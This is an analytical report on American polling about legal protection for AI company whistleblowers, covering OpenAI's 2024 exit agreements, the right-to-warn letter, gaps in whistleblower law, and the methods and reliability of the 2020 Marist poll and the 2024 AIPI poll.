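# Public support for legal protections for AI company whistleblowers

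## What AI employees could not say, and what they asked for in 2024

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to managers, an authority or the public. Some employers retaliate by dismissing or demoting the worker, suing, or withholding shares the worker has already earned. United States law forbids retaliation for some reports, called protected disclosures, and allows it for others. Whether a statute protects a report depends on who makes it, to whom and about what.

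In 2024 pollsters began to ask American voters whether whistleblower protections should cover people who work at AI companies. A scandal at OpenAI and an open letter in which AI employees asked for a "right to warn" prompted the questions. The answers are hard to judge without knowing what OpenAI's contracts forbade and how much of what the employees asked for was already law.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

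OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, after a set period. Employees tend to regard vested shares as wages already paid. In May 2024 investors valued the company at about $80 billion, so a departing researcher could own vested shares worth millions of dollars. On 17 May the news site Vox reported the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. In the passage that Futurism quoted, the agreement forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

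The agreement combined nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms. Nondisclosure terms, which are routine at technology companies, forbid a person to share a company's confidential information. Nondisparagement terms forbid criticism, even when it is based on public facts. A former employee who had signed the agreement could not safely have told an interviewer that OpenAI released a model too early, even if newspapers had already reported every fact behind that opinion.

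On 22 May, Vox published the documents themselves. Under the termination letter, departing employees had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their vested units. In two cases the deadline was seven days, and OpenAI's representatives pushed back when employees asked for another week or two to consult a lawyer. In return for signing, OpenAI offered only the equity the person had already earned. Most signed. One employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then threatened instead to bar him from future tender offers, the occasional sales a private company arranges so that staff can turn shares into money. He would keep his shares, but they would be worth little if he could never sell them.

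Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox accepted the first claim as technically true. The second is hard to reconcile with the leaked documents, which Gizmodo reported as a sign that he did know. Altman's signature is on the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The papers let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, traces the lifelong ban on criticism back to at least 2017.

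In a memo to former staff on 23 May, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, and not to enforce nondisparagement terms, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. A spokesperson added that OpenAI would remove those terms from its standard exit papers and release former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". That exception is probably why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to a majority of past employees rather than all. On tender offers, OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price and that it expected no change.

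OpenAI withdrew a good deal, but nothing in the reported memo or statement lifted the duty of confidentiality. A former employee whom OpenAI had released could now call the company reckless, but confidentiality still covered the internal test results behind that judgement. AI employees took up this restriction two weeks later.

### The right-to-warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter that Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and colleagues published on 4 June. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI scientists,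 endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. They said the companies have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with anyone else, and that competition for money gives them reason to stay quiet. Until governments supervise the companies, the signatories wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements allow employees to complain only to the company that may be at fault. They warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction.

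They asked the companies for four commitments:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by blocking a vested economic benefit.
2. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
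3. The company will let them raise such concerns openly, with those same bodies and with the public, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first commitment in May. The last two went further, and they are in tension. The third lets a company keep its trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is kept secret. The fourth would protect a person who publishes confidential information, some of which a company will surely call a trade secret. The signatories did not propose anyone to settle such disputes.

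The condition in the fourth commitment is also looser than it sounds in summary, because it makes public disclosure a last resort only at companies that have an adequate anonymous channel. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use that channel first once it exists. Until then, they wrote, employees should keep the freedom to take their concerns to the public.

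The signatories addressed employers, and none of the four commitments calls for a new statute. Pollsters who ask about legal protection are asking about a different kind of measure. A law binds companies that would never volunteer, and it must specify exactly which reports it covers.

One obvious complaint about the letter was that its signatories alleged very little. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific charge in the accompanying *New York Times* story was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer fairly suggested that the signatories' contracts might forbid them to say more, but this also meant that readers had to take a good deal on trust.

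### The complaint to the SEC and the letters from Congress

Other OpenAI insiders, or perhaps some of the same ones, had meanwhile complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes them only as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers. They filed the complaint in June and wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The complaint became public on 13 July through The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* and *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto.

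The complainants took their concerns about AI to the SEC because it has a rule against nondisclosure agreements that discourage people from reporting to the agency. They had to show only that OpenAI's contracts could keep someone from reporting a securities violation, not that any model was dangerous. Their charges, quoted in a U.S. Senate letter of 8 August 2024, were that the nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also charged that the agreements were themselves confidential and that employees had to waive the compensation that Congress offers to people who report. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) puts the SEC's awards since 2012 at more than $2.2 billion, paid to more than 444 whistleblowers.

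Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the complainants, told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The charges were therefore still allegations when pollsters surveyed voters that summer. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

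In a U.S. Senate letter of 22 July 2024, four Democrats and an independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements and to give up any power to keep critics out of tender offers. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would not enforce the agreements, though NDTV reported that the pledge again came with an exception for specific cases. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a senior Republican senator from Iowa with a long record on whistleblower law, asked for the revised contracts. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. His spokesperson told reporters, in a story carried by Press Herald, that his staff had asked for documents in July and had not received them. Also on 1 August, Altman said that in May OpenAI had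 also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, followed with the letter of 8 August. They asked how many reports had been made to the "Integrity Line", an anonymous hotline that OpenAI said it had opened in March, and what had happened to those reports. OpenAI's employee handbook now promised staff that they could report to any government agency, but the complainants said that their contracts prevented it, so Warren and Trahan asked which document governed when the two conflicted. They also noted that Microsoft had reversed its denial about the early use of GPT-4 in Bing, which gives Kokotajlo's one specific charge more weight than it had in June. They wrongly attributed to the open letter a statement of "lost confidence" in OpenAI that does not appear in it.

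Grassley, a prominent Republican, demanded the same contracts the Democrats did, so voters polled about AI whistleblowers had no simple party cue to follow.

### Dangerous but lawful

The right-to-warn signatories appealed to their employers because ordinary whistleblower protections, they wrote, "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated sector by sector, for railway workers or food processors, and has passed nothing comparable for AI. State law fills some of the gap, most importantly in California, where most developers of the leading models have their headquarters. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code protects workers who report a violation of any law or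 regulation to the government or inside the company. Federal trade-secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016 it has let workers disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or an attorney, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Suppose a safety tester at a Californian AI company finds that a new model, with a little coaxing, gives effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The managers read the test report and release the model anyway, and no law requires them to hold it back. The tester then emails the results to a federal agency. Under the law of 2024, section 1102.5 does not protect the tester, because the release broke no rule. It would not have protected a complaint to the managers either, since internal reports must meet the same condition. The trade-secret immunity does not apply for the same reason, so the company could dismiss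 the tester and sue over the emailed results.

A court might still decide that the dismissal violated public policy, or refuse to enforce the nondisclosure agreement. But the tester cannot know that beforehand, and the prospect of a lawsuit may be enough to keep them from sending the email. If the company had lied to its investors about the test results, the tester would have a violation to report, and section 1102.5 would cover a report of it to the government. For the original case, where there was no such lie, an Illinois statute is closer to what the tester needed. It protects employees who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

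Bullock and Arnold consider a similar case, in which a model can plan devastating cyberattacks. They concede that after a disaster, a prosecutor might find some broad criminal law that fits the company's conduct, but that does little for an employee who has to decide whether to speak up beforehand. California passed a law in 2025 to narrow this gap, and members of Congress introduced a bill the same year. Companies worry that wider protection would let staff carry trade secrets to competitors.

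Because of this gap, the meaning of a poll result also depends on whether the question was about reporting lawbreaking or reporting dangers. California workers already have protection when they report lawbreaking, but protecting AI company employees who report dangers would require new law.

### Reading a poll

Many polls on AI policy use an opt-in web panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys online, whereas a traditional poll contacts people at random. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the electorate in traits such as age, education and past vote. Weighting reduces precision. The effective sample size is the number of randomly drawn respondents who would give the same precision, and for 1,000 weighted interviews it may be only about 670. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 points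 in either direction at 1,000, nearly 4 at 670, and close to 6 for a subgroup of 300 Republicans. A party gap, the difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who support a measure, is less certain still, because chance affects both figures. With 300 effective respondents in each party, a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. The margin of error covers only chance in who was sampled, not biased question wording or differences between panel members and people who never join a panel. A plain support-or-oppose question lets people approve of a proposal without hearing any argument against it, while a forced choice makes them pick between two opposing statements, so its result depends on how well the pollster has put each side. The toplines, which give the full wording and the overall results, are therefore more useful than a press release, and the crosstabs,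 which split the results by party, age and other groups, are the place to check any claim about Democrats and Republicans.

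## The 2020 Marist poll on whistleblowers in general

In 2020, four years before pollsters asked voters about AI employees, the Marist Poll, a college polling institute in New York State, asked Americans about whistleblowers in general. Its figures are the closest thing to a baseline for the AI polls, and advocates of a federal AI whistleblower bill have cited them. However, the most quoted figure comes from a question about government workers.

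### What Marist asked

Whistleblower Network News, an online newspaper that covers whistleblower cases and law, commissioned the poll. One of its contributing editors, Stephen Kohn, represented the OpenAI complainants at the SEC in 2024. Marist Poll's *Whistleblower News Network Survey* (2020) reports that live interviewers telephoned 1,152 adults between 11 and 16 September 2020, on landlines and mobile phones that Marist had selected at random. This is a sounder method than an opt-in web panel. The sample included 964 registered voters and 723 people Marist judged likely to vote that November. The margin of error was 3.5 points for adults, 3.8 for registered voters and 4.3 for likely voters.

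Whistleblower Network News' *Marist Survey Results* gives the wording of the three questions. The first asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement "There should be stronger legal protections from harm for whistleblowers who are federal employees", with the further condition "who report fraud in government programs".

Marist then asked about "passing stronger laws that protect employees who report corporate fraud". Respondents could call this an immediate priority for Congress, "a priority but not an immediate one", or not a priority at all. Finally, Marist asked whether respondents would be more or less inclined to vote for a congressional candidate who wanted to strengthen "laws that protect employees who report corporate fraud", or whether this would "not have an impact" on their vote.

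On the question about federal employees, 86% of adults agreed, as did 86% of registered voters and 86% of likely voters, according to Popovich (2020), *Candidate’s Position on Increased Whistleblower Protections Influences 44% of Likely Voters*. On corporate fraud, 29% of adults wanted Congress to act as an immediate priority and another 53% considered it a lesser priority, according to Schweller (2020), *Likely Voters Demand Congressional Action to Strengthen Corporate Whistleblower Protections*. Among likely voters, 44% were more likely to vote for a candidate who backed stronger laws, 3% were less likely and 50% said it would make no difference.

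| Answer | Adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that federal employees who report fraud need stronger protection | 86% | 94% | 88% | 78% | 16 points |
| Call laws for employees who report corporate fraud a priority, immediate or not | 82% | 87% | 82% | 74% | 13 points |
| More likely to vote for a candidate who backs such laws | 44% | 56% | 45% | 27% | 29 points |

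Marist based the party figures on registered voters only. The margin of error for that group implies an effective sample of about 665, including roughly 205 Democrats and 185 Republicans. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a party gap of up to about 10 points on an evenly divided question. All three gaps are larger than that.

The widest gap, between Democrats and Republicans, reflects Republicans' lower interest in the issue rather than hostility to it. Only 4% of Republicans said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who supported stronger laws, the same share as among Democrats, but 63% of Republicans said it would not affect their vote, against 37% of Democrats. Popovich opens her article by claiming that most adults and voters "across the political parties" would be more likely to support such a candidate, but while 56% of Democrats said so, less than half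 of every other party group did.

In *No longer the ‘skunks at the picnic’*, an opinion article in The Hill, Kohn called it amazing that 27% of likely voters wanted Congress to act immediately on corporate whistleblowers, given everything else the country faced that year. He has a point, but about seven in ten did not think it urgent. Support for immediate action varied by race far more than general approval did. Almost half of Black and Latino respondents wanted immediate action, compared with 24% of white respondents.

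### How solid is the 86%?

The sponsor had a clear interest in the results. Schweller (2020), in *Exclusive Marist Poll*, announced that the public "unequivocally supports" more protection, and Kohn represents whistleblowers for a living. Marist conducted the interviews and published its tables, so there is no reason to doubt the counting. A sponsor can more easily influence a poll through the choice of questions, and all three questions are about strengthening the law for people who report fraud. None includes an argument against doing so or a description of existing legal protections.

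The agree/disagree format probably raised the 86% as well. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, because agreeing is polite and takes less thought than objecting. One way to measure this acquiescence bias is to read the opposite statement to half the sample, but Marist read everyone the same statement. The bias would have to be enormous to turn 86% into a minority, so the finding of majority support holds. The exact level is much less certain, and a gap of a few points between the 86% and a later figure for AI employees from a poll with another format would not show a difference in support.

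The question on corporate fraud avoids this problem, and 82% of adults still expressed support. It has a milder problem, because two of its three answers count as support and the middle one suits anyone who approves without caring much. More than half of adults chose the middle answer.

The weighting has a less important flaw. Marist adjusted the sample for age, gender, income, race and region, but its description does not mention education. College graduates made up 39% of the adults and were nine points more likely than other people to favour the candidate in the voting question. Even if their true share of the population were ten points lower, the 44% would fall by only about one point.

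Whistleblower Network News introduced the results by saying that 86% of Americans "strongly believe" in protecting people who report corporate or government fraud. But the question covered only government fraud, and the 86% combined people who agreed with people who strongly agreed. Kohn repeated the claim at the start of his article, then two paragraphs later correctly described the question as one about federal employees. By the following April, Equal Justice Society's *Demand President Biden and Congress Pass Stronger Whistleblower Protections* (2021) had shortened the finding to 86% of likely voters favouring stronger legal rights for whistleblowers, with no mention of fraud or federal employees. The 82% figure for corporate fraud is nearly as high, but Equal Justice Society's shortened version makes it look as if Marist had tested support for whistleblowers of every kind, including people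 who warn of a danger when nobody has committed fraud.

### Whistleblowers with names

The Marist poll asked about whistleblowers in general, but it followed a year of national argument about one in particular. In 2019 an intelligence officer's complaint about Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment, and the president and his allies attacked the officer. Mother Jones' *Federal Workers Less Likely to Report Corruption After Attacks on Whistleblower* (2019) reports a poll of federal workers from that December. About a third said the attacks had made them less likely to report wrongdoing, half said they made no difference and 16% said they were now more likely to report. The pollster randomly sampled subscribers to a trade publication, who only roughly represent the federal workforce. Still, nine months later 78% of Republicans told Marist that federal whistleblowers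 should have more protection, though many of them presumably did not object to the president's attacks on the officer.

Polls about Edward Snowden are better evidence of what people think of a particular person, because pollsters asked about him repeatedly. Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about government surveillance in June 2013. In a Quinnipiac University poll the next month, 55% said he was more of a whistleblower and 34% said he was more of a traitor. But in a survey that autumn, Pew Research Center (2013) found that 55% thought his leaks had harmed the public interest and 34% thought they had served it.

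Some people may have changed their minds between July and November, but the questions also differed. Quinnipiac made people choose between "traitor" and "whistleblower". Respondents who disapproved of Snowden but didn't think him a traitor had no good option, and Time's *The Edward Snowden Name Game* pointed out that "leaker" would have been more neutral. Another 2013 survey from Pew Research Center asked directly about legal consequences, and 54% wanted the government to prosecute whoever had leaked the classified information about the NSA programme. If that figure and Quinnipiac's were both about right, some people called Snowden a whistleblower but still wanted him prosecuted.

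So people who approve of whistleblowers in general do not necessarily approve of someone who has given away real secrets. An AI employee who published a company's confidential test results would be in a position somewhat like Snowden's, though the material would not be classified. People also tend to judge an employee more harshly for reporting wrongdoing to a newspaper than for reporting it to managers or a regulator.

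Opinion differed by age in both sets of polls. People under 30 said by 60% to 34% that the NSA leak served the public interest, while older people were evenly split. In the Marist poll, 54% of those under 30 favoured the candidate who backed stronger laws, compared with 39% of those aged 45 to 59.

### "Whistleblower" or "leaker"

Journalists noticed early that choosing between "whistleblower" and "leaker" was a judgement. Kent, in *Whistle-blower or leaker?*, told the staff of the Associated Press that a whistleblower is "a person who exposes wrongdoing", not just someone who claims that something is wrong. Whether Snowden had exposed wrongdoing was in dispute, so Kent told reporters to call him a leaker or describe what he had done. Time reported that the agency's editors expected public opinion to help settle the label eventually. That is a little circular, because the label also affects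 public opinion.

*Judging the actions of "whistle-blowers" versus "leakers"* reports three psychology experiments in which participants read the same kind of story with one word or the other. In one, participants imagined exposing a group's misconduct. Those who read "whistle-blower" saw their own conduct as more moral and said they would be more likely to speak out. Of the other two experiments, one described an employee of an organisation and the other described Snowden. Participants thought the person cared more about morality and about the group when the text said "whistle-blower", and this impression partly explained how much punishment they thought the person deserved. The result for Snowden is more surprising because participants probably already had opinions about him.

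In *Leaking v. Whistleblowing*, Gold (2018) argues that officials use the word "leaker" to weaken whistleblowers' rights. Gold works for the Government Accountability Project, a group that defends whistleblowers. Her leading example is Terry Albury, an FBI agent charged in 2018 with giving a news site the bureau's manuals on how it uses race and religion to choose whom to investigate. The manuals were official policy, so one must decide that the policy was wrong before calling Albury a whistleblower.

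The word "whistleblowers" therefore tends to raise support in a poll question about protecting them. Marist used it for federal employees, but both corporate questions referred to "employees who report corporate fraud" instead. Since 82% still gave laws protecting those employees some priority, the label cannot account for most of the support. The word "fraud", which Marist used in all three questions, may well have had a larger effect.

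### Party loyalty

The Snowden polls showed almost no party gap. Pew found that 59% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted him prosecuted, and according to Common Dreams' *Rebuking Political Establishment, Americans Say Snowden Is a Whistleblower, Not a Traitor* (2013), the view of him as a whistleblower also crossed party lines. Members of Congress from both parties were calling him a traitor at the time, so voters who follow their party's leaders had no reason to split by party.

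Marist found a 16-point partisan gap on federal employees and a 13-point gap on corporate fraud, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Ukraine affair could account for the gap on federal employees if Republicans associated "federal whistleblower" with a man they thought had tried to bring down their president. But since the gap on corporate fraud was similar and no president was involved, it is at least as likely that Republicans are a little less supportive of new legal protections for employees of any kind.

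Experiments can separate these two explanations because the researcher decides whom the story accuses. In *Partisan Bias in Responses to Sexual Misconduct Allegations Against Male Politicians*, Clarke, Klas and colleagues asked 182 Democrats and 159 Republicans to judge a female staffer's allegation against a politician of their own party or the other one. Republicans were less likely to believe the allegation whichever party the man belonged to, and neither side clearly favoured its own. In a second study, Republicans found the allegation more credible when the politician was a Democrat, while Democrats showed no such bias. An accusation of sexual misconduct is very different from a report of fraud, but the experiments show that a general party difference is separate from a reaction to the particular target. Marist's questions could measure only the general difference.

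There is less evidence about how people view whistleblowers themselves. *Same Scandal, Different Standards* (Duncan, Perryman and Shaughnessy, 2021) gave 591 people news of a whistleblower scandal, varying the news source and the target of the accusation to test whether readers' standards for fair reporting depended on either. *Examining Audience Trust of Official Source and Whistleblower Information Disclosure*, another online experiment, varied whether a news story relied on a whistleblower or an official. Preliminary results showed that conservatives trusted the whistleblower more and liberals trusted the official more. If that holds up, Republicans' lower support for protective laws does not come from a dislike of whistleblowers.

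Loyalty can hold back potential whistleblowers as well as the people who hear their claims. In *Whistleblowing in Political Parties*, Dawson (2025) ran a survey experiment on more than 1,000 Swedish politicians and found that prompting them to think about fairness could make them more willing to report members of their own party. Politicians are an unusual group, though, and most employees feel less loyalty to their company than politicians do to their party.

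Voters had no clear cue from their parties on AI whistleblowers in 2024, so the Snowden polls are a better guide than polls involving Trump to how Democrats and Republicans would divide.

### Fraud is the easy case

Marist's questions concerned employees who "report" fraud, so respondents could take for granted that the fraud was real. That wording fits a case like that of a clerk at a defence contractor who finds invoices for parts the company never delivered. The invoices and stockroom records prove the fraud, a court can rule on it, and the company has no legitimate interest in keeping it quiet.

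A safety tester is in a different position if the company releases a dangerous model without breaking any law. The test results may be accurate, but whether they show the release is too dangerous is a matter of judgement, and competent colleagues may disagree. No court can confirm that the tester was right, because there is no offence to try. If no disaster follows, nobody will know whether the warning was mistaken or whether it worked. The results may also be valuable to a competitor, so the company has a legitimate reason to keep them secret.

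A newspaper that followed Kent's rule would call the tester a "leaker," a less flattering word than "whistleblower," until someone established wrongdoing. Scholars often define whistleblowing more broadly, and *The Effect of Insider Versus Outsider Activism* (2025) includes reports of illegitimate or immoral practices as well as illegal ones. The tester might qualify as a whistleblower under that definition.

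Since 1978, federal law has protected most civil servants who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no one has broken a rule. The employees in Marist's 86% question already had this protection, at least on paper, while the tester does not.

Support for protecting the tester might be lower than Marist's figures because there is a real argument against it, or higher because a product that could kill people is more alarming than a false invoice. Marist's respondents did not have to consider either factor, or decide how much confidential company information they would let an employee reveal.

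## The June 2024 national poll on retaliation against AI employees

Marist had asked Americans about people who report fraud, but the first pollster to ask voters about people who warn that an AI company is being careless seems to have been the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that Daniel Colson founded to push for regulation of AI. AIPI questioned 1,481 voters online between 1 and 5 June 2024. According to its press release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 69% of voters supported making it illegal for an AI company to retaliate against an employee who leaks information to the public suggesting that the company is compromising safety. Support was 75% among Democrats and 68% among Republicans.

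The right-to-warn letter came out on 4 June, the fourth of AIPI's five days of interviews. Unless AIPI added the question partway through, it wrote the question and began asking it before the letter was published. OpenAI had already been in the news for weeks, and AIPI had polled on events there in November 2023 and May 2024.

### The May poll on OpenAI

On 18 May, the day after Vox reported the terms of the exit agreements, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,089 registered voters, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. According to AIPI's *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch, Support Federal Legislation*, respondents watched clips from OpenAI's demonstrations of GPT-4o, which it had just launched. AIPI also told them that many of the company's safety researchers had left, that OpenAI had disbanded its team on long-term AI risk, and that the team's departing head had complained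 that it had too few resources while new products took priority.

After this, 59% said the developments at OpenAI strengthened the case for government regulation of AI companies. A smaller share, 47%, now viewed the company less favourably, and 44% said the news made no difference to them. Two-thirds wanted OpenAI to prioritise safety over product development, after AIPI gave them the pros and cons of each.

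The 59% probably has less to do with the safety team than it seems. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and taken him back within days. The AI Policy Institute's *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* reported that 59% of voters thought that episode increased the need for regulation, while 13% thought it reduced it. The exact match is partly luck, since the margin of error is around 5 points. But a boardroom fight and the loss of a safety team are quite different events, and many respondents may have already wanted regulation and taken each as one more reason for it.

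AIPI's account of the May poll includes no question about the exit agreements or about employees who speak out. AIPI had used departing insiders' complaints as background for a question about regulating companies, and in June it asked whether the law should protect the insiders.

### Who speaks, to whom and about what

AIPI's June release links to toplines and crosstabs, but no copy of either could be found. The wording of the retaliation question is therefore unknown, as are the share opposed, the share who were not sure and the figure for independents. Anyone who quotes the 69% figure is relying on AIPI's one-sentence summary of the question.

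The only other description by someone with access to the results is Robertson (2024), *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk*, in Politico's technology newsletter. Robertson reported support for a law making it illegal for AI companies to "retaliate" against leakers concerned about AI safety. He put "retaliate" in quotation marks, so that word at least is probably AIPI's own. He also did not give the level of opposition, but the highest he gave for several other proposals in the poll was 19%. If a quarter of voters were unsure about retaliation, as they were about a rule on political advertising, about 6% would have opposed the law. If nobody was unsure, 31% would have. The lower end of that range is more likely.

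As AIPI summarises it, the proposal is very broad:

- **Who speaks.** The summary refers to "an employee". It does not mention former employees, although most of the people who signed the right-to-warn letter had already left their companies.
- **To whom.** The employee goes to the public. Nothing in the summary requires a prior report to managers or a regulator.
- **About what.** The information has to suggest that the company is compromising safety. The company need not have broken a law, and the danger need not be serious.
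- **Protected from what.** The company may not retaliate, but the summary does not define retaliation. Some respondents may have thought only of dismissal, although a company can also sue or withhold shares.

Existing statutes set stricter conditions for protection. Besides limiting what a worker may report, state laws typically require the worker to have reasonable cause to believe the allegation, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*. AIPI's summary contains no such condition.

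An engineer might post an internal schedule on social media because it shows that her company has cut safety testing of a new model from six weeks to one. If the schedule also revealed the launch date and two unannounced features, AIPI's proposal, read literally, would still protect her. The right-to-warn signatories would have expected her to use an adequate anonymous channel first if the company had one, and they wanted trade secrets protected when employees raised concerns openly. California's general statute would not cover a public post.

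A voter could therefore agree with the whole letter and still oppose the proposal in AIPI's poll, so the 69% may understate support for a narrower law, such as one that covers only reports to a regulator. But many supporters of the one-sentence proposal presumably never thought about the unannounced features, and some might have changed their minds if someone had pointed them out.

The wording could also have pushed answers in either direction. In the experiments on "leaker" and "whistle-blower", readers thought less of the same person when the story used "leaker", so "leak" probably lowered support in AIPI's poll. "Retaliate" has the opposite effect because it implies that the punishment is undeserved, whereas the engineer's employer would call it a dismissal for breach of contract. "Compromising safety" also presents the company as at fault before respondents have heard any details.

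Nearby questions may also have affected the result. AIPI asked about a former employee's accusation that OpenAI's lapses left it open to Chinese or North Korean espionage, and 76% were very or somewhat concerned. Robertson reported that result just before the 69%. If respondents saw the questions in the same order, having just thought about a careless AI company would favour the employee, but having thought about secrets reaching hostile governments would not.

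### The margin of error and the party gap

A margin of 5.0 points is wide for 1,481 interviews. If a share p of n randomly drawn people give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half and then equals 0.98/√n. For 1,481 people, that is 2.5 points. A margin of 5.0 points corresponds to (0.98/0.05)², or about 384 people. If AIPI's margin allows for weighting, as it seems to, the 1,481 interviews were only as precise as about 384 random ones.

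Very uneven weights can do this. Suppose a pollster counts one respondent in ten 14 times as heavily as everyone else, because that tenth belongs to groups that seldom join web panels. That tenth would supply about 60% of the weighted total, and the effective sample size would drop from 1,481 to around 380. AIPI's actual weights were no doubt more varied. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, another poll dated 3 May and apparently also from 2024, weighted people by "survey engagement" as well as by education, gender, race and past vote. If this means that careless respondents counted for less, it is a sensible precaution, but it reduces precision.

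AIPI may also have calculated its margins in different ways at different times. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* gives a margin of 3.4 points for another AIPI poll that summer, with a sample of 1,040. That implies an effective sample of about 830, more than twice that of the June poll, which is odd because the June poll was larger. Margins from other pollsters are also hard to compare. Data for Progress (2024), a polling firm, surveyed 1,225 likely voters on a web panel in the same month and reported a margin of 3 points, but described it as the margin associated with the sample size. AIPI's larger margin for the June poll is probably more realistic.

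With a margin of about 5 points, overall support for the retaliation law lies between roughly 64% and 74%, and there is no doubt that a majority was in favour. The party gap is much less certain. To estimate its margin one has to assume how the effective sample divides. Suppose that Democrats, Republicans and everyone else each make up a third of it, or 128 people, and that weighting costs each group the same precision. The margin on the difference between two groups is

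1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

With Democrats at 75%, Republicans at 68% and 128 people in each party, the margin of error on the 7-point gap is 11 points at 95% confidence. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from Democrats 18 points ahead to Republicans 4 points ahead.

Treating the parties as equal in size is a simplification. The Harvard CAPS-Harris Poll (2024), which surveyed registered voters at the end of that June, had 37% Democrats, 36% Republicans, 23% independents and 4% others. These shares give a margin of about 10.5 points, so the 7-point gap is still within the margin. AIPI would have needed an effective sample of about 320 in each party to distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

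AIPI's data are consistent with a partisan gap of 13 or 16 points, like those Marist found on fraud, so the poll cannot show that the parties agreed or that AI whistleblowers divide voters less than other whistleblowers do. Most Republicans did support the law. Their 68% support has a margin of error of 8 points, based on an effective sample of 128, so the lowest plausible figure is 60%.

The same assumptions give a rough figure for independents. If the three groups are equal in size and average 69%, support among independents was about 64%. With the Harvard CAPS-Harris shares, support among independents and others together was 62%, though rounding in the published figures could shift that by 3 points. Independents may therefore have been slightly less supportive than either party. This need not mean that more of them were opposed, since Robertson noted that Republicans and independents answered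 "not sure" more often than Democrats throughout the poll.

### Beside the other measures

AIPI asked the same voters about several other proposals, which makes for a fairer comparison than one with Marist's telephone poll.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI labs secure their most powerful models against theft | 80% | 84% | 84% | 0 points | 4% |
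| Create privacy protections when AI is used | 72% | 78% | 65% | 13 points | 8% |
| Regulate to prevent AI misinformation | 70% | 80% | 59% | 21 points | 7% |
| Forbid retaliation against employees who leak safety information | 69% | 75% | 68% | 7 points | not published |
| Make broadcasters disclose AI in political ads | 64% | 73% | 53% | 20 points | about 11% |

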